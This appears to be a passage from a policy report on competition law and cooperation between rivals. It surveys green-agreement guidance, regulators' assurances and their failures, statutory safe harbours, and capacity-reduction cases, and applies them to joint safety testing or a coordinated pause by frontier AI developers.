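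Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements* gives the CMA's three reasons for this exception: the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and binding national and international commitments. *Green agreements*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, quotes the CMA on the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change". During the consultation, Cleary Gottlieb's *Draft CMA Guidance on Environmental Sustainability Agreements* (2023) argued for extending the exception to other serious environmental harms with worldwide effects, but the CMA kept it to climate change.

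Under its "open-door policy", the CMA gives informal guidance to businesses, trade associations and charities that are still unsure about an agreement. They can approach the CMA early, while the American agencies want a detailed plan. The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action if it raises no concerns or the companies resolve the ones it raises. It also promises not to fine them if the agreement later turns out to break the law, as long as they did not withhold relevant information. The companies must keep the agreement under review. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* warns that none of this prevents foreign authorities from acting or private parties from claiming damages.

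### Fairtrade and the supermarkets' suppliers

In November 2023, the CMA gave its first informal opinion to the Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted UK supermarkets to sign longer contracts for bananas, coffee and cocoa. More secure sales would let producers invest in greener farming, according to Pinsent Masons (2023). The CMA allowed the plan. Fairtrade is best known for helping farmers earn a decent living, but HSF Kramer's *CMA issues first informal guidance to assist businesses in implementing sustainability agreements* (2023) notes that the British guidance does not cover broader social aims such as working conditions.

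The second opinion went to the conservation charity WWF-UK in March 2024. Five supermarkets had already promised that suppliers responsible for at least half of the emissions from their purchased goods and services would set net-zero targets. WWF-UK wanted leading supermarkets to raise the share to 80 percent and put pressure on suppliers, possibly by offering better payment terms to those that set targets or no longer stocking products from those that refused. WWF-UK estimated that 80 percent coverage could cut the sector's annual emissions by about 33 million tonnes by 2030, compared with 2019.

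The CMA (2024) found no restriction by object and thought the risk of significant harm was probably low. Each supermarket would choose which suppliers to include and how to reward or punish them, and would still set its own prices. The CMA compared the plan with the existing promise rather than with no action, so it looked mainly at the extra 30 percentage points. *The CMA's Open-Door Policy on Green Agreements* (2024), in the trade publication ThoughtLeaders4 Competition Magazine, advises other applicants to focus on such incremental benefits.

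The CMA admitted that it lacked data on costs and could not rule out some harm to competition or consumers. It did not consult the suppliers, who stood to bear much of the cost, but told WWF-UK to come back if the suppliers raised credible objections. The US Justice Department had faced similar uncertainty about the patent exchange in 2013 and had given no view. AI developers with an untried plan would probably prefer the British approach, but an authority that has heard only from the applicants may have more reason to change its mind later.

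Even this light review took almost a year. WWF-UK applied on March 29, 2023, before the guidance was final, and then answered two formal requests for information and a set of follow-up questions.

### Shell and TotalEnergies

In 2022 the ACM approved a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies to store carbon dioxide in empty gas fields under the North Sea. The two competitors would jointly offer their storage to customers during the launch phase of a project called Aramis. Other companies with empty gas fields could connect to the pipeline later, according to Competition Policy International's *Dutch regulator says Shell, TotalEnergies can collaborate on CO2 storage*.

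The ACM concluded that the companies needed to cooperate to start the project, and that the benefits for their customers and society outweighed a slight restriction of competition. MLex's *Shell-Total CO2 storage plan fleshes out European antitrust debate on sustainability* reports that the ACM gave a view only because the plan concerned sustainability, and that its letter shielded the companies from sanctions if the ACM later found a problem.

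Shell and TotalEnergies had an easier case than the supermarkets in the chicken case, who wanted to withdraw a product that people were buying. The two companies were creating a new service, and only its first phase depended on joint sales.

### Cartels in green clothing

Companies might use a public aim as a pretext to raise prices together. BEUC (2022), the European consumer organisation, warned that a loose policy could encourage greenwashing, in which consumers pay more or have less choice and the promised benefits never arrive. The danger is real because the companies know much more than the authority about what an improvement costs, and they profit from exaggerating that cost.

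Published guidance does not appear to have attracted many applicants. The CMA had issued two informal opinions by March 2024, according to Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance* (2024). The European Commission sent its letter to the port operators in July 2025, two years after publishing its sustainability chapter. These figures leave out companies that relied on the guidance without asking for advice, and a cartel would be unlikely to ask. But they suggest that offering informal advice is not enough to make competitors cooperate. A competition lawyer quoted in Taylor's *CMA Guidance on Green Agreements only goes so far* predicted that the British guidance "may not make much difference".

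### What could apply to AI safety

The British guidance covers only environmental agreements, so frontier developers could not rely on it for an agreement about dangerous models. They could still use the CMA's reasons for treating climate change as exceptional. Many people consider the risk from advanced AI very large, and public concern about it is easy to document. The third reason, the UK's binding climate targets, is harder to apply to AI because the UK has no comparable target for AI risk. If governments adopted one, developers would have a much stronger argument for similar treatment.

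The European Commission's chapter is more promising because it can cover social aims. Its rule about buyers may also be less of an obstacle than it appears, since a catastrophe would harm people who use AI models along with everyone else. The Commission warns that buyers and beneficiaries are less likely to overlap substantially when benefits are spread across a large part of society. But if the users' own share of the benefit exceeds their loss, the agreement does not make them worse off to protect other people.

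For a catastrophic risk, even a small share could be enough. Suppose a safety agreement costs each user €20 a year in higher prices and delayed features. When governments assess safety rules, they often value preventing one death at a few million euros. At €3 million, the agreement's benefit to users would match its cost if it reduced each user's annual risk of death by one in 150,000.

The main difficulty would be proving a reduction of that size. The ACM could ask shoppers about chickens, and WWF-UK could estimate tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody can reliably measure how much a particular agreement would change the odds of an AI catastrophe. AI researchers also disagree widely about how likely one is. The Commission gives special weight to reports from public authorities and recognised academic bodies. When numbers are unavailable, it will accept other evidence that shows a clearly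 identifiable benefit to consumers. Developers could probably meet that test more easily for a specific danger, such as a model that helps criminals break into bank accounts, than for the end of civilisation.

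## Where assurances have failed, and clearance that binds courts

A company that holds an assurance can still face legal action. The authority may change its policy, or learn new facts and reopen the matter. Customers and rivals may sue regardless of the authority's view. Some companies also abandon joint plans because they fear officials who never offered them an assurance. A few laws offer protection that binds courts, but each covers only certain kinds of agreement.

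### The IEEE letters

IEEE, the engineers' association whose optional royalty policy the Justice Department cleared in 2007, writes the technical standards for WiFi. Owners of the patents behind such standards usually promise to charge reasonable rates, but they and manufacturers can disagree greatly about what is reasonable. In one dispute over an IEEE standard, Motorola first asked Microsoft for $6 to $8 per Xbox, and a court later set the rate at about three and a half cents.

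In 2014 IEEE proposed to spell out what the promise meant. Under the proposal, a patent owner that made the promise could not ask a court to block a manufacturer's products unless the manufacturer refused to take part in a lawsuit over the rate or to obey the result. The owner also could not charge for the value its patent gained from being in the standard. IEEE received 680 comments on its drafts, and its patent committee approved the final version by three votes to two. Critics said that companies wanting lower royalties had taken over the process. IEEE's board of governors approved the change only on condition that the Justice Department sent a favourable letter.

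The Department of Justice did so in February 2015. It thought the policy was unlikely to harm competition because companies would still negotiate their own rates, and because a patent owner could decline to make the promise and still help write the standards. It also thought the policy fit the direction of American patent law. It said it was not judging whether the policy was right for IEEE.

In September 2020, under a different administration, the Department of Justice took what it called "the extraordinary step" of supplementing its earlier letter. Makan Delrahim, then head of the Antitrust Division, wrote that if the two analyses differed, the new one would govern.

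| | 2015 letter | 2020 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| **Court orders that block products** | Limiting them makes it harder for patent owners to demand excessive royalties | Patent owners need them as a bargaining tool, and limiting them could discourage invention |
| **How to set a royalty** | Starting from the smallest saleable part that uses the patent may be appropriate | Courts accept several methods, and recommending this one could give it too much weight |
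| **Main danger** | Patent owners who raise their demands once manufacturers depend on the standard | Manufacturers who use a patent and put off paying for it, a danger the 2015 letter had ignored |

Delrahim gave three reasons for writing. First, people kept citing the 2015 letter as an endorsement of the IEEE policy, including South Korea's competition authority when it penalised the chip maker Qualcomm in 2017. Second, law and policy had changed. Third, the IEEE policy seemed to be driving patent owners away. Between January 2016 and June 2019, owners of WiFi patents refused to promise reasonable terms in 77 percent of their replies to IEEE.

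Some of the department's reasons reflected real changes. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled for Qualcomm against the FTC and rejected the idea that a company risks antitrust liability if it doesn't base royalties on the smallest part. The refusals were also new, although patent owners who disliked the policy had an obvious reason to refuse. But the department defined current law and policy in a footnote as the positions of three government agencies, including its own. It had withdrawn its support for an earlier statement on patent remedies, then cited that withdrawal as a reason its letter was out of date.

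The supplement lasted about seven months. On April 15, 2021, after another change of administration, the department restored the 2015 letter "to its original state", according to MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy* (2021) and a statement quoted in Perlman's *Does DOJ's Rebranding Of Patent Policy Letter Hint At More?* (2021). The department moved the supplement to the general advocacy part of its website and removed a watermark it had put on the original letter.

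The department never threatened to sue IEEE, so in a narrow sense its assurance held. But White & Case's *DOJ Antitrust Division quietly walks back prior administration-era support* concluded that the supplement had "effectively gutted" the letter. Anyone suing IEEE in late 2020 could have quoted the department in support. Perlman reports that the Division had never updated a business review letter before. Michael Carrier, a law professor who had criticised Delrahim's patent policy, told Perlman that it "wouldn't be a positive development" if letters were overturned whenever a new head of the Division held different views.

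AI developers have reason to worry about the same thing, since American administrations have disagreed about AI at least as sharply as about patents. A letter based on market facts would probably survive a change of government better than one based on the importance of AI safety. IEEE's letter relied partly on a prediction about where patent law was heading, which the next administration could easily attack.

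### The German ice cream cases

The European Commission reopened its file on the ice cream maker Schöller because a new competitor complained. Schöller supplied German shops, kiosks and cafés on condition that they bought ice cream only from it. According to the Court of First Instance's *Schöller Lebensmittel GmbH & Co. KG v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), Schöller notified the Commission of its standard contract in May 1985 and had a comfort letter by September. Officials wrote that the contracts were compatible with competition law because retailers could leave after two years, which gave other producers a way into the shops. They reserved the right to reopen the case after "any appreciable change" in the law or the facts.

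Mars began selling ice cream bars throughout Germany in 1990 and found many retailers already tied to Schöller or to its larger rival, Langnese-Iglo. Mars complained in September 1991, and ten weeks later the Commission told Schöller that it was reopening the case, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1992* (1992). The Commission eventually condemned both companies' exclusive contracts for individually wrapped ice creams. It also refused Schöller an exemption and gave it three months to tell retailers that the contracts were void.

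Schöller argued in court that a comfort letter should bind the Commission as firmly as the formal exemption it replaced. It also argued that nothing important had changed since 1985, because the Commission should already have considered new competitors when it decided that year that they could still reach the shops.

The Court of First Instance was not persuaded. The Commission had made only a provisional analysis in 1985, mostly from Schöller's own information. Since then, Mars and Jacobs Suchard had entered the market, and the Commission had learned more about the freezers Schöller lent to retailers for its own products only. A kiosk with no room for a second freezer could not easily stock Mars's products. The court thought these developments justified a closer look, but it held that the Commission had no power to forbid Schöller to sign new exclusive contracts.

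Langnese-Iglo had no comfort letter of its own and tried to rely on Schöller's. The Commission replied that the letter had expressly allowed for reopening, according to an early order in the dispute, the Court of First Instance's *Langnese Iglo GmbH and Schöller Lebensmittel GmbH & Co. KG v Commission* (1993). Langnese-Iglo took its case to the Court of Justice, whose ruling was worse for holders of comfort letters. In *Langnese-Iglo v Commission* (October 1998), the court held that once the Commission reopens a case, it can also use facts that already existed when it sent the letter, if it learned of them only later.

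A company therefore cannot rely on a comfort letter to settle everything that was true when it arrived. If four frontier developers told the Commission about a shared release test but left out a related agreement on access to computing power, a later complaint could bring that agreement into the case. The most likely complainant would be a company like Mars, a newcomer that had no part in the original agreement and was hindered by it. A rival may even be able to challenge the letter itself. In *Case T-241/97* (2000), the Court of First Instance treated a comfort letter from the Commission's staff as an act that could be contested before it.

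### Private suits over patent pools

People sued over the patent pools for DVDs and digital video even though the Justice Department had issued favourable letters for them. In 1999 the department cleared a DVD pool whose members included Matsushita, Hitachi and Toshiba. Matsushita later sued Cinram, a disc manufacturer, for infringing its patents, and Cinram answered that the pool broke antitrust law. Cinram lost that argument in the 2004 Delaware case, in which the judge was strongly persuaded by the department's letter.

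MPEG LA, which ran a pool of patents on video compression, received its letter from the Justice Department in 1997. In 2010 the software company Nero sued it, alleging among other things that MPEG LA had misled the department about the independence of the expert who decided which patents belonged in the pool. A federal court in California dismissed the suit. Other plaintiffs could try the same approach, since a customer's lawyer can compare the published request with what the companies later did.

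The dispute over Avanci is a weaker test. Avanci licenses car makers to use mobile technology patents held by many owners. Continental, which makes the units that connect cars to mobile networks, sued in 2019 because Avanci and the patent owners would license car makers but not their suppliers. The Justice Department sent Avanci a favourable letter in July 2020, while the case was pending, but the letter covered a newer set of licences for 5G.

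That September, the trial court dismissed Continental's claims. Continental had alleged that the patent owners lied to standards bodies about offering fair terms, but the court reasoned that using deception to charge more does not normally exclude rivals, according to A&O Shearman's *Round 2 Fifth Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Standard Essential Patent Holders*. In February 2022 an appeals court went further and held that Continental had no right to sue in federal court. It withdrew that opinion in June and upheld the dismissal on antitrust grounds instead, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Fifth Circuit Withdraws February Opinion in Continental v. Avanci* (2022).

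The final opinion was so short that lawyers disagree about what it decided. Mintz (2022) says the court agreed that Continental had described no antitrust violation, while Baker Botts says it decided only that Continental was the wrong company to bring the claim. Neither reading depends on the department's letter.

None of these plaintiffs won, which should reassure a company with a letter, but Avanci and its partners still spent about three years in court. Patent pools also had the advantage of decades of court decisions on joint licensing, which a new kind of safety agreement would lack.

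A letter also offers little protection abroad. On July 27, 2026, in a case brought by Tesla, the UK Supreme Court ruled that English courts could decide whether Avanci's royalty for 5G patents was fair (Clayton and Diehl, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Opens the Door for Implementers*). The dispute is about licence terms rather than antitrust, so Avanci had little reason to expect an American letter to prevent it.

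Competition authorities don't defer to one another's letters either. In November 2025, four months after the European Commission cleared the car makers' licensing group, Dina Kallay of the US Justice Department brought up the Commission's letter at a conference in London. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) lists her remarks under the department's concerns about collusion in such groups. Frontier developers sell the same models in the US and the EU, so they would want an assurance from each authority.

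### Car makers, insurers and American politics

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with California to keep improving their cars' fuel economy while the Trump administration relaxed the national rules. Their targets were a little easier than the Obama administration's, but much stricter than the planned replacement. In late August, a week after President Trump attacked the companies on Twitter, the Justice Department wrote to ask whether they had broken antitrust law by agreeing with one another.

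The companies had a respectable defence. Each had dealt with a state government that had its own authority over car emissions, and American law gives people considerable freedom to petition governments together. Delrahim, who headed the Division at the time, argued in a newspaper article that popular aims do not excuse collusion. That is sound law after the engineers' case, but it applies only if the companies colluded. The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case.

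The four companies do not seem to have been deterred. They signed binding agreements with California that August, and Volvo joined them. But they had the support of a powerful state, and their product was already regulated. A frontier developer considering a first safety agreement might reasonably be more frightened by a federal investigation that began a month after the announcement. The car makers could not have foreseen the investigation from any published guidance.

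Insurers did abandon a joint climate commitment when they faced antitrust risk. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, grew to about 30 members who promised to cut the emissions associated with the businesses they insured. Munich Re, one of its founders, left in March 2023, saying it could not pursue the goal collectively without exposing itself to material antitrust risks. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members, questioned whether the alliance was legal and demanded documents. Allianz, AXA, Swiss Re and many others left within weeks. By that summer most members had gone, and in 2024 the United Nations replaced the alliance with a forum that set no targets.

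Many of these insurers were European. The European Commission had published a draft of its sustainability chapter in March 2022, and the British authority its draft guidance a month before Munich Re left, but neither could protect an insurer from an American state. This is probably the clearest evidence that guidance from one authority does little to help a company that fears action by another.

Companies faced political pressure as well as antitrust risk. Republican officials objected to climate policies in principle, and some states withdrew public money from asset managers they considered hostile to oil and gas. A company that wanted to leave a climate alliance could cite legal risk without saying that it had changed its mind about the climate. But the legal risk was real. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that the asset managers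 had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. The two federal antitrust agencies filed a brief supporting the states, and in August 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Two of the defendants had already left a climate alliance for asset managers before the judge ruled.

An agreement on AI safety could become just as partisan if state attorneys general saw it as a way to censor models or slow American industry.

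### Export certificates

Congress has sometimes given companies protection that also works against private plaintiffs and the states. Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, companies that want to cooperate in selling abroad can apply to the Commerce Department for a certificate of review. The department has 90 days to decide, and the Attorney General has to agree. The applicants must show that their plan would not:

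- substantially reduce competition in the United States or restrain a rival's exports
- unreasonably raise, lower or stabilise American prices
- involve unfair methods of competition against rival exporters
- be likely to bring the exported goods or services back for sale in the United States

A certificate removes criminal liability and nearly all civil liability under federal and state antitrust law for the conduct it describes. Someone injured by that conduct can still sue by arguing that the conduct fails one of the four conditions, but can recover only the actual loss, with interest and legal costs. The court presumes that the holder complied. If the holder wins, the plaintiff pays the holder's legal costs, which is unusual in American law. The government can revoke a certificate when the conduct no longer meets the conditions.

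The certificate is much stronger than a business review letter because it directly limits what a plaintiff can win. But it covers only exports. Developers usually offer the same model to American and foreign customers, so a safety agreement that applied only to foreign customers would make little sense. The certificate also gives no protection under the laws of the countries the companies export to.

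### Research filings

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is easier to use. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Within 90 days of signing their agreement, companies in a qualifying venture send the Justice Department and the FTC a notice that names the members and describes the nature and objectives of the work. The government then publishes a short version of the notice, and the companies do not need anyone's approval.

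Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, even if its members never filed a notice. If they did file, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. This limit on damages also applies to claims under state antitrust law, including suits by state attorneys general on behalf of their residents. A plaintiff whose claim was frivolous may have to pay the defendants' legal costs.

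The Act defines joint research broadly enough to include experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. Several forms of cooperation that Felstead lists could probably qualify. Developers might share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller companies that could not otherwise afford thorough tests. They might also jointly build a model solely to evaluate other models. Felstead suggests that Congress could base new protection for AI developers on existing laws on joint research.

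The Act's exclusions matter more for agreements that go beyond research. It generally does not protect members who agree to restrict how they sell or distribute products developed outside the venture. It also does not protect agreements to limit members' other research, unless the limit is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales, unless the venture reasonably requires them. A group could therefore file for a joint programme to find dangerous capabilities, but the filing would not cover a promise by members to hold back their own models if the programme found such a capability.

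Congress extended the limit on damages to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in their work. If a standards body wrote a common AI safety test, a filing might protect the body, but not its members, from triple damages.

### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the federal government to bring competitors together when it finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Act defines national defence to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

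The government has to sponsor the agreement. An official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC, invites companies and others with an interest, and chairs the meetings. The meetings have to be on the record. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement with less effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years, and the Attorney General can renew it.

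A company that takes part gains a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal law and similar state laws. The company must prove that it was developing or carrying out the agreement and that it followed the rules. It loses the defence if its purpose was to violate antitrust law. Unlike a research filing, this defence defeats the whole claim.

The government has used the procedure for emergencies. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency put into effect an agreement for making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. In 2025 the Department of Energy began setting up agreements with companies that supply nuclear fuel. The pandemic agreement took months to write, far longer than the first pandemic business review letters, so it came too late for drug makers or hospitals that needed an answer in April.

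Developers cannot make the government start this process. An administration that regarded dangerous models as a threat to infrastructure could use Section 708 for exchanges about cyberattacks, and perhaps for more. One that wanted American developers to move as fast as possible would probably refuse. To get the protection, developers would also have to meet with officials present, which some would welcome and others would not.

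### Authorisation in Australia

Australia still has a system similar to the one the European Commission used before 2004. A company can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) to authorise an agreement that might otherwise break competition law. If the law treats that kind of agreement as a cartel, the applicants have to show that its likely public benefit outweighs the likely harm.

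The ACCC consults customers, rivals and other interested parties, and publishes a draft decision before its final one. It normally has six months to decide, which it can extend with the applicants' consent. In urgent cases it can grant interim protection much sooner. In March 2020, when shoppers were emptying the shelves, it took only days to let the large supermarket chains coordinate supplies.

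While an authorisation is in force, neither the ACCC nor a private plaintiff can successfully sue under the provisions it names over the conduct it covers. The ACCC can attach conditions and usually sets an end date. It can revoke the authorisation if circumstances change materially or if the applicants gave it false or misleading information, but only after another public process. People who object can ask a specialist tribunal to review the decision.

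Public benefit is a broad concept in Australia and can include safety, so the ACCC could weigh the kind of argument that the US Supreme Court refused to consider from the engineers. The ACCC would still need evidence. Schöller's problem could also arise in Australia, since a new competitor may count as a material change, but the company would keep its protection until the ACCC completed the process for removing it.

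Authorisation has no effect outside Australia, so it would not stop a class action in California, and none of the largest frontier developers is based in Australia. The authorisation scheme is more useful as a model for other countries' laws.

### What a $100 million claim would cost

Suppose four frontier developers run a joint testing programme, and their customers claim it cost them $100 million in higher prices. If the customers win and the developers have no protection, the court triples the loss and the developers owe $300 million, plus the customers' legal costs, which can be large.

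A favourable business review letter can make the customers less likely to win, for example because a judge finds the Justice Department's reasoning persuasive, but it does not reduce the $300 million award if they do win. A research filing reduces the award to $100 million plus interest and costs, as long as the programme qualifies and the developers filed in time.

For a rough comparison, assume that the customers have a 20 percent chance of winning and that a letter would cut this to 10 percent. These figures are invented to illustrate how the two kinds of protection work.

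| Protection | Award if the customers win | Chance that they win | Expected award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 20% | $60 million |
| Favourable letter | $300 million | 10% | $30 million |
| Research filing | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Both | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |

On these numbers, a filing is worth more than a letter, and the filing needs no approval. A letter would be worth more only if it cut the customers' chance of winning to below about 7 percent. The developers could also make a filing and get a letter.

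The average doesn't show the worst case, which is what a company's lawyers fear most. American antitrust law lets the customers collect the whole award from any one of the four developers, and that developer cannot make the others contribute. A small developer could therefore owe $300 million over a programme in which it played a minor part. A filing cuts that amount by two-thirds, but a letter does not reduce it.

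The saving shrinks if the developers did more than they filed for. Suppose $60 million of the loss came from the joint research, and $40 million from a side agreement to delay their own products. The court would award the $60 million once and triple the $40 million, for a total of $180 million.

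## Agreements to produce less as precedents for a pause

A coordinated pause would delay products. Most past assurances are a poor guide to how competition authorities would treat one, because they went to companies that wanted to produce more or work together better. The closer precedents are cases where rivals agreed to scrap factories, withdraw a product line or hold back a technology, which has happened occasionally. The European Commission exempted several of these agreements under its old notification system. Authorities and courts have stopped others, and two German car groups paid large fines for holding back a cleaner technology.

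### Closing surplus factories

By the early 1980s, European makers of synthetic fibres such as nylon and polyester had far more capacity than they could use. Any of them could have closed plants alone, but the first to do so would have borne the cost while its competitors benefited. Ten large producers therefore agreed to cut capacity together. A British minister put the reduction at about 480,000 tonnes by mid-1986 (Hansard, *Synthetic fibres agreement*, 1983). The producers did not divide up the market, whereas an earlier agreement, from 1978, had also shared out sales and met with objections (Hansard, 1980).

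The producers notified the Commission of the new agreement, and in July 1984 the Commission exempted it for a limited period. The Commission thought that market forces had failed to remove the surplus, and that customers would benefit from a healthier industry whose members could specialise. Customers could still choose between suppliers, because each producer still set its own prices.

In April 1994 the Commission exempted a similar plan by Dutch brick makers, who had agreed to close surplus plants and share the cost. The Commission gave some weight to the workers' interests, since a joint plan could make the closures less painful for them.

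The brick exemption may have had unwelcome results. In a question to the Commission in the European Parliament (2002), a member alleged that the industry had unlawfully stretched the exemption to facing bricks, which are used on the outside of buildings. The member also alleged that prices had risen dramatically and that a few companies now dominated the market, but blamed mergers as well as agreements. Whether or not these allegations were true, an authority that lets rivals shrink an industry cannot easily make it grow again.

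The fibre producers' problem resembles the one AI developers describe, in which nobody wants to move first. But fibre and brick makers were scrapping plants they could not keep busy, so their customers lost little, whereas AI developers would be holding back models that people wanted to use.

### The Irish beef processors

Irish beef processors also had too many plants. In 1998 a study for the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, and the next year a ministerial task force came to similar conclusions. In 2002 the ten main processors, with about 93 percent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society to carry out the advice. Those that stayed in the industry would pay others to leave, which would remove about a quarter of its capacity.

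The European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) sets out the terms:

- Companies that left would put their plants out of use, or sell them only to buyers outside the island of Ireland. The remaining processors could buy equipment for spare parts or as a backup.
- Nobody would process beef on the land for five years.
- The companies that left would not compete in Irish beef processing for two years.
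- Companies that stayed would pay a levy of €2 for each animal they slaughtered up to their usual number, and €11 for each one above it.

The society notified Ireland's Competition Authority of the agreement. The authority objected in June 2003 and went to court the same month. The Irish High Court found no breach in 2006, and the authority appealed. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the European Court of Justice whether such an agreement was a restriction of competition by object.

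The society argued that it was rescuing an industry, not harming customers, because the remaining processors could meet all the demand and were free to set their own prices and output. It also cited the fibre and brick decisions.

The European Court of Justice ruled against the society in November 2008. It held that the processors' motive, even if it was only to deal with a crisis, was irrelevant to whether the agreement restricted competition. The motive and the time limits could count only towards an exemption under Article 101(3). The fibre and brick makers had also needed exemptions, so their cases did not help the society avoid the prohibition. The court also noted that the €11 levy discouraged the remaining processors from growing, and that the limits on selling plants would keep newcomers out. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements between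 competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions, the most serious kind.

The case went back to the High Court, where the society could still have won an exemption by proving that it met all four conditions. According to *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, published by the CCPC, Ireland's competition authority, the European Commission submitted its own observations, which it had done in a national court only three times before. In January 2011 the society gave up its claim and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs. After more than seven years of litigation, no court had finally decided whether the plan's benefits could have justified it.

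A coordinated pause would be easier to reverse than the beef plan, because developers would not demolish any facilities. But it would closely resemble the plan in other respects, since nearly every important rival would take part, for a limited time and for a reason the government might well share. Under the beef judgment, European developers would probably need an exemption for a pause, however good their reasons.

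The United States makes no allowance for industries in crisis. In its contribution to the OECD's *Crisis Cartels* (2011), the American government said that cartels are illegal in any economic climate and that hard times are no defence. It cited its experience in the 1930s, when Congress let industries write codes that set prices and production quotas. The codes reduced output and raised prices. The submission was about recessions, not dangerous products, but an AI developer would have trouble finding an American equivalent of the fibre and brick exemptions.

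### Phasing out inefficient washing machines

The washing machine agreement behind the European Commission's later guidance on sustainability is the most encouraging of these cases. In October 1997 CECED, the European association of appliance makers, notified the Commission that most of its members would stop making or importing the least efficient machines, those in energy classes D to G. The participants held more than 95 percent of the EU market, according to a summary on the legal database vLex.

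The Commission exempted the agreement until it expired at the end of 2001, as Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reported in February 2000. The official title of the European Commission's *2000/475/EC* (2000) dates the decision to January 24, 1999, but the year looks like a mistake, because a document from the EU's Economic and Social Committee, EESC (2004), gives the date as January 24, 2000.

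The agreement took cheap machines off the market, so it restricted competition. But buyers of more efficient machines would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, usually within about three years. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. Manufacturers would still compete over price, brand and performance, and none had to give up a technology that customers might prefer to the one they kept.

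Outsiders could check whether the manufacturers complied. The EESC lists reports to the Commission for every year from 2000 to 2003 and names an accounting firm as the agreement's notary. The reports continued after the exemption expired.

AI developers could most easily copy this kind of agreement to retire old systems with weak safeguards, since customers could move to newer ones. Under a pause, customers would keep the existing models but wait longer for better ones, with no saving comparable to a lower electricity bill to compensate them.

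### The Dutch coal plants

Dutch electricity companies wanted to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, three at the start of 2016 and two in July 2017. The closures were part of the Energy Agreement of September 6, 2013, a national pact between employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. Because the companies had worked out the closures together, their trade association, Energie-Nederland, asked the ACM, the Dutch competition authority, whether the plan was legal.

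The ACM concluded on September 26 that it was not. Its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* explained that the five plants made up about 10 percent of Dutch generating capacity. Without them, more expensive plants would have to run more often. An energy research institute estimated that wholesale electricity prices would be about 0.9 percent higher on average from 2016 to 2021.

The ACM then estimated the monetary value of the cleaner air. It valued the reductions in nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, which were subject to national limits, at the cost of other measures that the country would no longer need. It valued the reduction in fine particles by the harm to people's health that it would prevent.

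| Average per year, 2016–2021 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Less nitrogen oxide pollution | 1.5 million kg at €9.40 | €14 million |
| Less sulphur dioxide | 2 million kg at €5.40 | €11 million |
| Fewer fine particles | 0.1 million kg at €44.30 | €4 million |
| **Total benefit** | | **about €30 million** |
| Higher electricity costs | | €75 million |
| **Shortfall** | | **about €45 million** |

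The plants would also have emitted 4.7 million fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but the ACM gave this almost no weight. Europe caps emissions by issuing a limited number of tradable permits, so other companies could buy the permits the Dutch plants no longer needed and emit more. If the ACM had valued each tonne at about €10, roughly twice what a permit cost at the time, the benefits would have matched the costs.

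The same objection could defeat an AI pause that left out important competitors. If other developers rented the computing power that the pausing companies had stopped using for training, some of the dangerous work would move to those developers. The pausing companies would need to show how much they had reduced total risk, not how much less of it they were creating themselves.

Energie-Nederland said that its members would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. The ACM replied that a benefit must follow directly from the agreement. Because the companies had to prove their case, the ACM also refused to give them the benefit of the doubt over uncertain forecasts. AI developers' estimates of risk are even less certain than those forecasts.

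According to Don's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, critics of a newspaper article by a member of the ACM's board mainly complained that the authority should have judged the whole Energy Agreement and that it had greatly underestimated the benefits. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because if the authority judged whole agreements, rivals could get a restriction approved by attaching it to something popular. The second is stronger, at least for anyone who doubts that others would have used every spare permit.

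The opinion was provisional and did not commit the ACM either to open a formal investigation or to refrain from one if the plants closed (Tweede Kamer, 2013). The companies nevertheless dropped the joint plan.

### How the coal plants closed by law

In July 2014 the economics minister, Henk Kamp, told parliament how the government would replace the plan. In his letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Duurzame ontwikkeling en beleid* (2014), he considered nine options and rejected all five that built on the original agreement. The companies could have increased the environmental benefits, for example by taking emission permits off the market. But they would still have struggled to show that they needed to restrict competition, since the government had other ways to reach the goal.

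Kamp also considered separate deals between the government and each company. He thought these would probably fail as well, because the companies had already agreed on the closures together. Likewise, if AI developers negotiate a joint plan with one another first, it may be too late to rewrite it as separate commitments to a government. Kamp thought that moving all the plants into a single company, which would then decide to close them, was mainly a cosmetic change.

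The government instead chose a legal minimum for efficiency. From January 2016, coal plants would have to turn at least 38 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, rising to 40 percent from July 2017. The oldest Dutch plants converted about 37 percent and the newest 46 percent. Both dates matched the companies' plan, and all five plants had closed by the summer of 2017.

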